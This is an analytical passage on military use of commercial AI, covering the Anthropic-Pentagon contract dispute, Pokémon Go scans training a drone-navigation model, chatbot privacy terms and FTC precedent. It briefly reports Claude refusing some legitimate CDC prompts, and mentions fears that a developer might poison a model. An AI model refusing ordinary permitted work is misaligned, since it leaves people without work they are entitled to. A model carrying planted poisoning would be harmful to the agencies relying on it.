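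If she stays, the company can point out that she knew, which on Lawson's view makes her partly responsible for a contract she can't change. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) carried a similar complaint about privacy notices in general, arguing that most people are simply trying to use a product and that companies should bear the heavier obligations because they design the systems and understand the downstream uses.

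A company could give users a better way to opt out by adding a separate switch that keeps their chats out of any model the company sells to defence customers. The switch would also show what share of users object when asked, which nobody knows now.

An app's settings can't protect people who don't use the app. Privacy International asks for clear and transparent contracts, but also suggests that companies that can't write guardrails into their government contracts should perhaps not work with governments at all. Laperruque calls the details of OpenAI's agreement an "essential starting point". He wants public debate and policy to settle questions of this size, rather than contract terms that companies negotiate with the government in private.

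## The case for leaving the limits to government and law

Neither the Pentagon nor the privacy campaigners who oppose it think that a company's executives should decide how a government may use AI. The Pentagon would rely on existing law, as the government interprets it, while the campaigners want legislatures to pass new laws that bind the government whichever supplier it uses.

### Who answers for a war

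In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that he also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, explained the reasoning a month later in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use*. He said that Congress writes the laws on surveillance, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations, and that it "is not democratic" for one company to then dictate further policies of its own.

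Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, but not the head of a software company. In Michael's view, a contract term that forbids a lawful operation therefore moves part of the decision to people voters don't control. President Trump made the same point more crudely when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

Michael compares AI with aircraft. In a podcast interview transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), he said that a manufacturer doesn't tell the department where it can fly a plane. Rozenshtein uses the same comparison in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), although he thinks the Pentagon treated Anthropic far too harshly. He asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029, whose supplier,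 xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, and argues that this president should be able to drop xAI.

The example is a good test of whether people like company limits in general or only Anthropic's. But it supports the government's right to change suppliers, which Anthropic never disputed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. He accepts that a company may "decline its business", but argues that a supplier can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A condition in a contract is not a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Thayer's objection is also to selling with conditions, so it doesn't apply to a company that refuses to sell to the military at all.

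Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the company's restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the government may not force a company to rewrite its code for government ends.

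Anthropic accepted much of the Pentagon's premise. Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He told Michael in an email that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Similarly, an aircraft maker doesn't choose the missions, but it tells the air force how fast the plane can safely fly.

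This reply works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic argued mainly that Claude isn't reliable enough. It works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but a model that did the job perfectly would be more objectionable. On surveillance, the company was making a decision that the Pentagon thinks belongs to Congress. Amodei's defence is that Congress hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible.

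### A tool that might be withheld

In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael also makes the practical argument that he needs "a reliable, steady partner" who won't "wig out in the middle". He gave Anthropic scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. By his account, the company offered an exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm, and he answered that he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. In the later podcast, he said Anthropic's people had told him to call them if the missile came, though he acknowledged that they deny it.

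CDR Salamander, a military blogger, recognised the problem from his time at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul, where his job included planning around the restrictions some countries placed on their troops in Afghanistan. A commander might have 2,500 soldiers in a district on paper but only 100 available for combat.

How serious the danger is with AI depends on how a model could fail during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, so it couldn't switch one off mid-operation, which is the obvious fear. Anthropic also can't see the military's prompts.

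A model might also refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, for example, Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix. The military would not want to discover such a refusal during a missile attack, but it can look for refusals when it tests each new version before approving it for use.

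The developer could also change the next version. Fortune (2026) reported Michael's worry that a rogue developer might "poison the model". The appeals court that sided with the Pentagon took a related point seriously, since the department needs new versions and Anthropic trains each of them (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion). But every developer that supplies updates poses this risk, and an "all lawful uses" clause doesn't remove it, because a developer intent on sabotage could still sign the clause.

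The Pentagon's choice of OpenAI to replace Anthropic also complicates the argument. OpenAI says that its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud and that it controls the safety software around them, which can check whether anyone crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI has more technical means of interrupting the military than Anthropic had. Tillipman asks which would prevail if that software blocked a lawful use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have reassured the Pentagon about its authority by telling his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The dispute looks to be more about who claims the authority to decide than about who has the technical means to interrupt the military.

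Michael has a stronger argument about dependence. He said that the department was relying on a single vendor when the dispute began, and any buyer in that position should worry. The usual remedy is a second supplier, and the Pentagon now has several. The missile scenario also has no bearing on surveillance, because analysing a million Americans' browsing records does not have to be done in 90 seconds.

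### Whether democracies need suppliers' help

Some people think AI companies should welcome military customers, because authoritarian states will arm themselves with AI whatever American firms decide. Amodei shares that premise. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that she wanted one of the world's best AI companies "on the team". Rozenshtein adds that autonomous weapons might in some situations reduce both civilian and military casualties. By this argument, users like Dana get something in return for their data, because the models help defend the country they live in.

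People can believe this without accepting the Pentagon's terms. Probasco saw nothing wrong with a supplier asking how the military was using a technology that "fails in unpredictable ways". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was at the centre of the Pentagon's Project Maven when Google's staff protested against it in 2018, said he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google. Fortune (2026) reports that he called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable" and thought large language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings". Hegseth's strategy instead assumes that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using models that behave imperfectly, and people who agree about China can disagree about whether that is true.

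### How much "lawful" rules out

A former CIA lawyer argues in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that the law sets very little limit, contrary to what the Pentagon's position assumes. Few statutes restrict which weapons the US may use, and those that do, such as the ban on chemical and biological weapons, don't concern AI. A use that is only arguably illegal doesn't breach a "lawful purposes" clause, and courts have decided so few national security cases that the legality of almost any use is arguable. The lawyer imagines autonomous drones stationed around the world, with orders to attack a country's leader whenever the software judges that this would serve US interests. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal but isn't clearly illegal now. Getting a court to rule on it in advance would be hard, because nobody would yet have an attack to sue over.

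The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which it can rewrite. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the directive doesn't ban weapons that find and attack targets without a person's input, but it requires senior officials to check that a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing.

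Governments can interpret laws in secret too. A secret US court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under a 2001 statute, and the public learned of it only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Under the government's reading of the law at the time, a company that signed an "all lawful uses" contract in 2010 would have accepted that programme without knowing it existed. Congress banned this kind of collection in 2015, but Scott (2026) points out in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that agencies can now get around the ban by buying data from brokers. Scott works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group.

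Michael answers that the department has always complied with the law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios (*AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026) that existing policy was sufficient and that the dispute had more to do with personalities and politics. The Pentagon could also reply that voters and courts can correct a bad law or a loose interpretation of one, but have no say over a company's policy. That is a good argument when the interpretation is public, but voters can't punish officials for one they have never heard of.

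### Why campaigners want statutes

EFF supported Anthropic, but it doesn't want Americans' privacy to depend on negotiations between technology companies and the government. It welcomes chief executives who do the right thing but doesn't trust them to keep doing it. Amodei agrees with EFF about who should protect that privacy, saying in an interview that EFF quotes, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

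A company's promise binds only that company. Rozenshtein predicted in February that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI from someone else, and the Pentagon has since replaced Claude. Altman had expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want".

Companies also change their promises without giving users a say. OpenAI amended its terms on surveillance within days, after a public backlash. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions during the talks, and users had no vote on which two it kept. Scott cites a report in the New Yorker that the company was content for its AI to analyse messages gathered under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law under which agencies also collect Americans' communications. If that is right, many privacy campaigners would have chosen a different limit on surveillance from Anthropic's.

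Even a firm contractual promise is hard to enforce. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was a more flexible kind, which gives the parties only the remedies they negotiated. Ending the contract may not help either, since by then the government has already done what the supplier objected to.

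If one developer refuses to let its model analyse Dana's weather-app location records after an agency buys them, the agency can use another developer's model. Congress could forbid the agency to buy the records without a warrant, which would block that purchase whichever model the agency planned to use.

The Brennan Center wants such a ban for some kinds of sensitive data. It also wants Congress to restrict autonomous weapons and require the Pentagon to test risky systems and report their failures. Huddleston (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches similar conclusions about data in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*. She prefers rules about what the government does with data to rules about AI itself, because rules about data use would still apply when the technology changes. She wants a narrow law on weapons that addresses the decision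 to use lethal force, because a broad ban could also cover ordinary uses such as alerts about security breaches. Rozenshtein would let Congress regulate suppliers as well, by specifying what they must or mustn't build into systems for the government.

By Michael's own reasoning, the Pentagon should accept any of these laws because elected officials would have made them, but Congress hasn't passed them. EFF notes that the House passed a bill against government purchases of personal data in 2024 and the Senate stopped it. Until Congress acts, leaving the limits to the law mostly means leaving them to the Pentagon. EFF can therefore defend a company's right to refuse while objecting to a system that relies on refusals. Companies might influence legislation too. Toh and Ayoub found that industry leaders are taking a growing part in policy on the buying, testing and oversight of technologies in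 which they have a financial stake.

Many of the people affected have no vote on these limits. A German whose chats helped to train a model can't vote for members of Congress, and the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Undocumented immigrants and temporary visitors in the US can't vote there either, and they fall outside the usual legal definition of a "U.S. person". Leaving foreigners to the protection of their own governments and the laws of war, as a defender of the Pentagon might suggest, may be a fair arrangement between states, but it doesn't explain why a company with users in a hundred countries should defer to one government on behalf of them all. In China, the same deference would mean handing over user data whenever officials asked.

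The proposals from EFF, Scott, the Brennan Center and Huddleston restrict what governments may do. None of them would stop a developer from training on Dana's chats and selling the model to an armed force, or require the developer to tell her. Even a company that left every military decision to elected officials would still have to decide whose chats to train on and what to tell those users.

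## Pokémon Go scans and a navigation model for drones

The American company Niantic developed Pokémon Go, a game that sends players to real places to catch cartoon creatures on their phones. From 2020, Niantic also invited players to film those places. A company it later spun off now offers armed forces a navigation model built partly on that footage. Niantic decided whose footage to train on, and what to tell those people, years before it had a defence partner.

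In June 2026, the Dutch newspaper Trouw linked Pokémon Go scans to a navigation model for drones, and NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026) reported its findings in English. This is the clearest public example of user data feeding a model that a developer later offered for military use, although no public evidence so far shows an armed force using the model.

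### What players filmed and what they agreed to

The scanning began in 2020, though press accounts often date it to 2021. In *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning* (2020), Niantic invited its most advanced players to film PokéStops, the landmarks where players collect items, from as many angles as possible. It told them the videos would help it make 3D maps and improve the game's augmented reality, which draws digital creatures into the camera's view. It also promised to blur faces and number plates, and said the videos were not tied to player accounts.

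In October 2020, Niantic added scanning to the game's daily tasks for players at level 20 and above, at first excluding children's accounts (Niantic, 2020). The next year it let players upgrade a PokéStop together, with 10 scans for one level and 25 for the next. Players could also earn Poffins, a treat for their companion Pokémon. *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?*, an article on the player-run site Pokémon GO Hub, calls Poffins a worthy reward for the walk.

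Niantic asked players to opt in the first time they tried to scan. According to DroneXL, a drone news site that recounted Trouw's findings, opting in meant accepting extra terms. PC Gamer's *Pokémon Go data was used to help train AI systems* quotes the clause in those terms that gave Niantic a perpetual licence, which it could transfer to another company or sublicense.

In the Niantic forum thread *Wayfarer and Ingress Updates*, a player quoted a longer version of the user content clause, which grants the licence "in connection with operating and providing the Services". If the same words govern scans, a player could argue that navigation for someone else's drones is not one of the Services. Niantic could reply that its mapping platform is a service too.

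So players who read only the announcement would have expected a better game, and even those who read the licence would have learned only that other companies might use the scans, not which ones or what for. "I was just playing a game," Floris De Hingh, a 34-year-old Dutch player who had filmed inside his own flat, told Trouw.

Within weeks of Niantic's announcement, Carter and Egliston (2020) warned in *Why Pokémon Go's plan to 3D-scan the world is dangerous* that game companies might harvest data on players' surroundings for profit. Niantic could hardly have foreseen the particular defence deal, but it could have foreseen that somebody would want the scans for something other than a game.

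### How a camera finds its place without GPS

A GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals, which tall buildings can reflect and an enemy can jam. A visual positioning system (VPS) uses a camera and a stored model of the surroundings instead.

Suppose Dana and thirty other players film the same statue. Software picks out details that appear in many frames, such as the tip of the statue's sword, and calculates where each camera stood and where the tip is in space. *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024), by two Niantic researchers, describes a further step, in which Niantic trains small neural networks that store a map of each place in their weights. When someone points a phone at the statue, a network estimates which points in space the picture shows. The software then looks for the camera position from which those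 points would appear where they do in the picture.

The geometry is simple for a single object. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sees a 3-metre statue from 10 metres away at this height:

height in picture = focal length × real height ÷ distance = 1,000 × 3 ÷ 10 = 300 pixels

If the statue is only 200 pixels tall, the camera must be 15 metres away. Fully describing the camera's position takes six numbers, three for its location and three for the direction it faces. Each recognised point gives two equations, one from its column in the picture and one from its row, so three points are barely enough. Real systems use many more and discard those inconsistent with the rest. Brachmann and Prisacariu report accuracy to the centimetre.

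A network trained on a single place can't help someone standing behind a church if its training footage shows only the front. Niantic's answer was the Large Geospatial Model, which combines what these local networks have learned. With data from thousands of churches, such a model can predict reasonably well what the back of a church looks like when players have filmed only the front.

Dana's film could therefore help an army in two ways. It could improve the map of one statue in Ohio, which is useful only in Ohio, and it could make the general model slightly better at interpreting streets everywhere, including places where nobody played.

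Hayden (2026), in *Ground Truth*, describes a version released in April 2026 that works with or without a scan of the site. Precise positioning still requires a scan, while a coarser mode uses terrain data, other maps and the device's own sensors. In a town that players had never filmed, soldiers would get the coarser mode unless they scanned the town themselves.

The size of the collection is uncertain because sources differ on what they count. NL Times, following Trouw, reports nearly 30 billion scans, while Fortune (2026) reports 30 billion images. The company's own figure, in TechRepublic's *Delivery Robots Hit Streets Backed by Niantic’s Pokémon GO-Era Mapping*, is more than 30 billion "posed images", which are images stored with the camera's position and direction.

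The 30 billion figure must refer to images rather than scans. In late 2024 Niantic was receiving about a million scans a week, each with hundreds of images. At that rate, collecting 30 billion scans would take nearly 600 years, but collecting 30 billion images would take about three years at 200 per scan. Some of the images may not come from Pokémon Go, since Niantic also collected scans through other games and through Scaniverse, its scanning app.

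### The split and the defence partnership

In 2025 Scopely, which belongs to a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, bought Niantic's games for $3.5 billion. Niantic's mapping business became a separate company, Niantic Spatial, which kept the scans and was led by Niantic's founder, John Hanke. It started with $250 million, including $50 million from Scopely, according to Road to VR's *‘Pokémon Go’ Maker Niantic Sells Off Gaming Division*. The company that held players' scans was therefore no longer the one that ran the app and could message them.

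Players struggled to find out where new scans were going. In a forum thread titled *What happens to scan data taken with Pokemon GO?*, one complained that none of the companies had made an official statement. According to Pokémon GO Hub, the game's producer, Michael Steranka, said in an interview after the sale that data was still going to Niantic.

The scanning tasks disappeared from the game around the start of June 2026, according to Mein-MMO's *Pokémon GO quietly removes an annoying feature in the game* (2026). Niantic Spatial told Android Authority that ending scanning and data sharing was part of the planned handover to Scopely. It did not say when sharing stopped, so players may have kept filming for Niantic Spatial after it announced a defence partner.

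That partner was Vantor, a prime contractor to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for maps and satellite imagery. Vantor was called Maxar Intelligence until October 2025. On 16 December, Vantor (2025) and Niantic Spatial announced that they would combine their systems. Niantic Spatial would supply positioning on the ground, and Vantor would supply Raptor, software that finds a drone's position by matching its camera feed to 3D terrain. A drone and a person on the ground could then share coordinates even under jamming.

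The companies planned field tests for early 2026. By March, Tory Smith, a product director at Niantic Spatial, had reported early results in *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026). He said the system had cut positioning error by up to 70%, to about 1.5 metres in many scenarios, compared with around five metres for ordinary GPS. He listed a "soldier-borne device" among the things the system could locate.

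Niantic Spatial can also sell to the Pentagon without Vantor. On 13 May 2026, Niantic Spatial (2026), describing itself as a "dual-use" provider, announced that government agencies could buy its positioning system through Tradewinds, the Pentagon's marketplace for AI products. On 8 June, two days after NL Times published its story, Niantic Spatial (2026) announced a similar listing on a US Army marketplace. The listings allow purchases, but neither announcement mentioned a sale. Most of the press questions in June were about Vantor, and Vantor's answers don't establish what an agency would get by buying directly from Niantic Spatial.

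### What the companies admit

The two companies' statements conflict less than the headlines do. Taylor (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* that both companies confirmed the scans had trained Niantic's foundation models and that Vantor had not received the scans themselves. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*, Niantic Spatial explained that a model is a product of training and not a copy of the data.

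| Question | Niantic Spatial | Vantor |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scans train Niantic Spatial's models? | Yes, among other data. It told Trouw that they trained an "early version" | Yes, it told Taylor |
| Has Vantor received the scans? | No | No |
| What does Vantor use to find a position? | Niantic Spatial's ground system, once the two are combined | Its own 3D data, made from satellite images |
| Did the scans train the model Vantor will field? | "No new information" about the partnership | Declined to tell Trouw |

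Vantor's point about satellite data applies to the half of the system that works from the air. The ground half comes from Niantic Spatial, and Vantor told PC Gamer that it was "exploring adapting" that technology. Niantic Spatial says it no longer receives Pokémon Go data, but that assurance doesn't cover the scans it already used.

Android Authority noted that nobody had shown a direct link between players' scans and Vantor's work, but there is good circumstantial evidence of one. Niantic said in 2024 that it was using players' scans to help build the Large Geospatial Model. Niantic Spatial's technology chief, Brian McClendon, said in the joint announcement that this model would give the combined system its shared frame of reference. The company would have had to build a separate version to supply Vantor with a model free of the scans, and it has not claimed to have done so.

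It is harder to judge how much the scans matter. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethics and technology professor at Delft University of Technology, told Trouw that the system "would never have progressed so quickly" without them. He called the players' contribution indirect and perhaps minimal, "but still effective". Van den Hoven has not seen the training records. Niantic's researchers had seen them, and in 2024 they wrote that few organisations had access to data of this kind, which put Niantic in a "unique position". They had a product to promote, and they presented the scans as its advantage.

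### Why one scan is so hard to trace

Van den Hoven also said that developers add so much data to a model that the original contributions can no longer be traced. Dana's film of the statue would be hard to trace even before training. Niantic said that it did not tie scans to accounts, which protects her privacy but also means that she can't simply ask for hers back. Someone at the company would have to find it by place and time.

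Training then discards most of what Dana filmed. Niantic's 50 million local networks had 150 trillion parameters in total, or about three million each, which is how many numbers a one-megapixel colour photograph contains. A network that size can't store the thousands of images it is trained on, so it keeps only what helps it locate a camera. If thirty other people filmed the statue, the map would be almost the same without her scan.

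Even so, the company can know which scans went into the local map of one statue and can retrain that small network without a particular scan. An outsider can also tell that somebody must have filmed an obscure statue if positioning beside it is precise.

The general model is a much harder case because it draws on billions of images and changes from version to version. Engineers may start a new version from the old one's weights or train it to imitate the old one's answers. The new version can then be influenced by players' scans even if its own training files include none, so we can learn little from the phrase "early version" about whether later versions benefited from those scans. Niantic had also released a small part of its data to academic researchers, and it can't recall those copies.

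DroneXL concludes that all this makes Vantor's denial impossible to disprove, which is true for outsiders. But DroneXL confuses tracing one scan with tracing the whole collection. A developer can normally look up which datasets and older weights went into each version of a model. Niantic Spatial should be able to say whether any players' scans were used to train the version it supplies to Vantor, or any earlier version it was built from, and Vantor, as its partner, can ask.

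### What each position would have required

Leaving government to set the limits would have required the least of Niantic. It obtained a licence in 2020, and six years later Pentagon agencies opened their marketplaces to its successor. But the law may do little to restrict the use of film of a statue, since data protection rules cover personal data and Niantic had blurred the faces and left out the account names. Van den Hoven wants the European Commission to set clear rules. Tom Sulston, of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, told Taylor that regulators should test whether a use is in the user's best interests.

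In 2020, Niantic could easily have ruled out military use of players' data with one sentence in the licence. At the split, it could have made that limit binding on whoever received the scans. By December 2025, keeping the data out of military products would have been expensive, because the company would have had to train a separate model for Vantor on other material, such as satellite images and film from people it paid. It could have kept using the existing model for civilian customers like Coco Robotics, whose delivery robots rely on the same positioning system.

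A complete refusal to serve armed forces is harder to defend here than for a system that picks targets, because positioning software tells a drone where it is, and the drone may be carrying medical supplies. Van den Hoven did not object to military use as such. He told Trouw that it would be a good development if the technology helped Ukraine win a just war, though he worried about it falling into the wrong hands. He complained that the players "have clearly been fooled", which is an argument for disclosure.

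A disclosure in 2020 could not have named Vantor. Iris Muis, a data ethics specialist at Utrecht University, told Trouw that users can't picture how a company might use their data years later. But the prompt could have mentioned navigation software for other customers, possibly including armed forces. Hanke would not have found military customers far-fetched, because he had run the mapping firm Keyhole. It took money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, in 2003, and its services supported US troops in Iraq.

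Niantic had another opportunity to tell players in November 2024, when its researchers described uses in robotics and logistics in a company blog post. The post did not mention defence, and players would have had to find it themselves. After the split, Niantic needed Scopely's cooperation to put a notice in the game. The natural time for one was December 2025, before players filmed any more PokéStops. De Hingh would still have missed it, because he had grown bored with the game's updates and quit months earlier.

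## What consumer terms promise, and the law on changing them

Niantic could point to a licence that its players had accepted. Chatbot companies rely on similar clauses in their terms of service and privacy policies, and they often rewrite those clauses. The promises Dana can enforce against a company depend on the wording in force when she typed her message and on how far the law lets the company change it afterwards.

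### What five developers tell their users

Most developers train on users' chats unless the users object. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, "unless you opt out". Google, Anthropic and Meta have the same default.

None of the five developers' clauses on user data mentions defence customers, but most are broad enough to cover a model built for such a customer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to use chats "to develop other products and services". The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, give it a licence to use what people type into Grok "for any purpose". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists developing new services among the company's purposes. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) is a little narrower, since it refers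 to improving and developing "our Services".

| Developer and date of document | Trains on chats by default? | How to stop it | How long it keeps chats | Selling and sharing | Widest stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 May 2026 | Yes | Data controls, privacy portal or Temporary Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Doesn't "sell" personal data; shares some with marketing partners | "improve and develop our Services" |
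| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 (widest use from its October 2025 terms) | Yes | Privacy settings or an Incognito chat | Up to five years, de-identified, if training is on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Doesn't "sell" personal data as the law defines it | "to develop other products and services" |
| Google, 29 June 2026 | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Turn off Keep Activity or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years if a reviewer has read the chat | "we do not sell your personal information to anyone" | "Develop new services" |
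| Meta, 16 December 2025 | Yes | No switch for US users; an objection form in Europe | No fixed period | Doesn't sell personal information | Improving its products and developing AI |
| SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | Yes for people who aren't logged in; others can choose | Account setting | Up to 30 days after a deletion request | Licence is "transferable, sublicensable" | "for any purpose" |

Meta's chatbot runs inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so the company's general privacy policy applies to it. Similarly, anyone who uses Grok inside the social network X is under X's terms, not SpaceXSI's.

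Opting out doesn't keep every chat out of training. Anthropic still trains on chats that its safety systems flag, partly to "advance our safety research". Google's settings don't control whether it uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. If a user turns off Keep Activity and then sends Google feedback about one bad answer, Google also collects the user's last 24 hours of chats.

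These documents change several times a year. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, records a newer Anthropic policy from 10 September 2026, which mainly changed the rules for Korea. OpenAI replaced its US policy on the same day, and the changes ConductAtlas lists mostly concern advertising. The training opt-outs stayed in place.

### What a promise not to sell data covers

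A promise not to sell personal data doesn't stop a company from selling an air force a model trained on chats. The promise also doesn't rule out sharing data. OpenAI says it may share de-identified data with third parties, for example to help improve its services.

Companies can also narrow such promises. OpenAI used to say that it neither sold personal data nor shared it for targeted advertising. *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* sets the old and new wording side by side, and only the promise about selling remains. xAI (2023) promised not to share, sell or rent personal information to third parties, apart from some listed exceptions, and added that it "will not do so without updating this policy". That wording only required xAI to update the policy first, though a reader could have taken it as a firmer commitment.

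Two other companies in Elon Musk's group have opened user data to outsiders. Morris (2024) reported that X had told users that "collaborators" could train AI models on their data from 15 November 2024. *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally* (Duong, 2026) reports a similar change in January 2026 at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which also removed its statements about not selling user data. Wording like this could cover a defence contractor, though there is no public sign that any collaborator is one.

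### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic was stricter than its main rivals about training on user data. It wrote in an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models". It made exceptions for chats it had flagged for safety review, material that users reported and users who had opted in.

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic reversed its default, announcing in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans if they allowed it. Anthropic called this giving users a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair. Existing users had to make a selection in a pop-up window to keep using Claude after the deadline, which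 Anthropic moved from 28 September to 8 October (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*, 2026). But according to The Verge's report, *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, the window had a large "Accept" button and a training switch that was already on, so users who pressed the button without turning the switch off agreed to training.

Old chats stayed out of training unless the user resumed them. Suppose Dana told Claude about her back pain in July 2025 and left the training switch on in September. If she never returned to that conversation, Anthropic would not train on it. If she reopened it in November to ask about a new exercise, her July messages would also become available for training, because the company uses "the entire related conversation", according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

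According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if she later turns the setting off, the company won't use her past or future chats in new training runs, but runs already under way will still include them. If she leaves it on, Anthropic may keep her chats in de-identified form for up to five years.

Anthropic said it made the change because chats would help it detect scams and abuse and make Claude better at coding, analysis and reasoning, which would lead to "better models for all users". It had signed its Pentagon contract the month before. The announcement mentioned Claude for Government once, in a list of services that the change didn't apply to. An attentive reader could learn that Anthropic wouldn't train on a government's chats under the new terms, but not that a government might use a model trained on the reader's own chats.

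This was a fairly open change of terms, with an email, a pop-up window and a deadline. A smaller edit was easier to miss. In January 2026 Anthropic's policy allowed it to use chats "to train our models and improve our Services". A line-by-line comparison by ConductAtlas shows that by July the purpose had become "to train and improve Anthropic AI models", with no mention of services. Anthropic's own summary of the July changes doesn't include this edit. It probably made little legal difference, since the consumer terms already covered other products, but it removed a phrase that a user might have cited to argue that Anthropic could use her chats only to improve Claude as she knew it.

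### Why business and government accounts differ

By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what business customers type into ChatGPT Enterprise or send through its API. Anthropic's change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Education, government or API customers. SpaceXSI has separate enterprise terms. Businesses would be unlikely to send trade secrets to a supplier that might train on them, and a large customer can negotiate its terms, while Dana can only accept them or leave.

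If Dana's hospital buys a business account, the stronger promise covers her work chats but not her chats at home. Signing up for a personal account with her work email is an imperfect fix, because OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI may all link that account to her employer's, and the employer's administrator may then be able to read her chats.

### Changing the terms under US law

The US has no general federal privacy law. The main restraint on a company that rewrites its promises is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

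The FTC's leading case on changed privacy policies is from 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC alleged that the retroactive change was itself unfair, and the company settled.

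In February 2024 the FTC's staff applied the same reasoning to AI. They warned that a company may break the law if it starts sharing people's data or training AI on it and discloses this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. A company that wants to use old data in a new way should therefore ask its users first. It has much more freedom with data it collects after clearly announcing a change. Anthropic's treatment of old chats looks sound by that standard, though a regulator might still ask whether a switch that was on by default gave people a real choice.

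The warning came in a staff post, which has less force than a rule or a court judgment. Users can't sue under the FTC's statute, so it protects them only when the agency acts. They could sue for breach of contract or under state law, but companies' terms discourage such suits. Anthropic limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, and treats continued use after a change as agreement. SpaceXSI sends most disputes to courts in two Texas counties and has users waive class actions where the law allows.

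### The Ever order

The closest US precedent for using a consumer app's data in a product for security customers is Ever, a photo-storage app made by Everalbum. In 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum later told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched it on. But only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union got that choice. For everyone else face recognition was on, and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019.

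Meanwhile the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos between September 2017 and August 2019, combined them with public datasets and used the result to develop face recognition software. It sold the software to business customers under a brand that became Paravision. NBC News reported in 2019 that the company was also marketing the software to police forces and the military, though its contracts at that point were with private companies. Customers received the software but not the photos, just as a chatbot model can be sold without the data used to train it.

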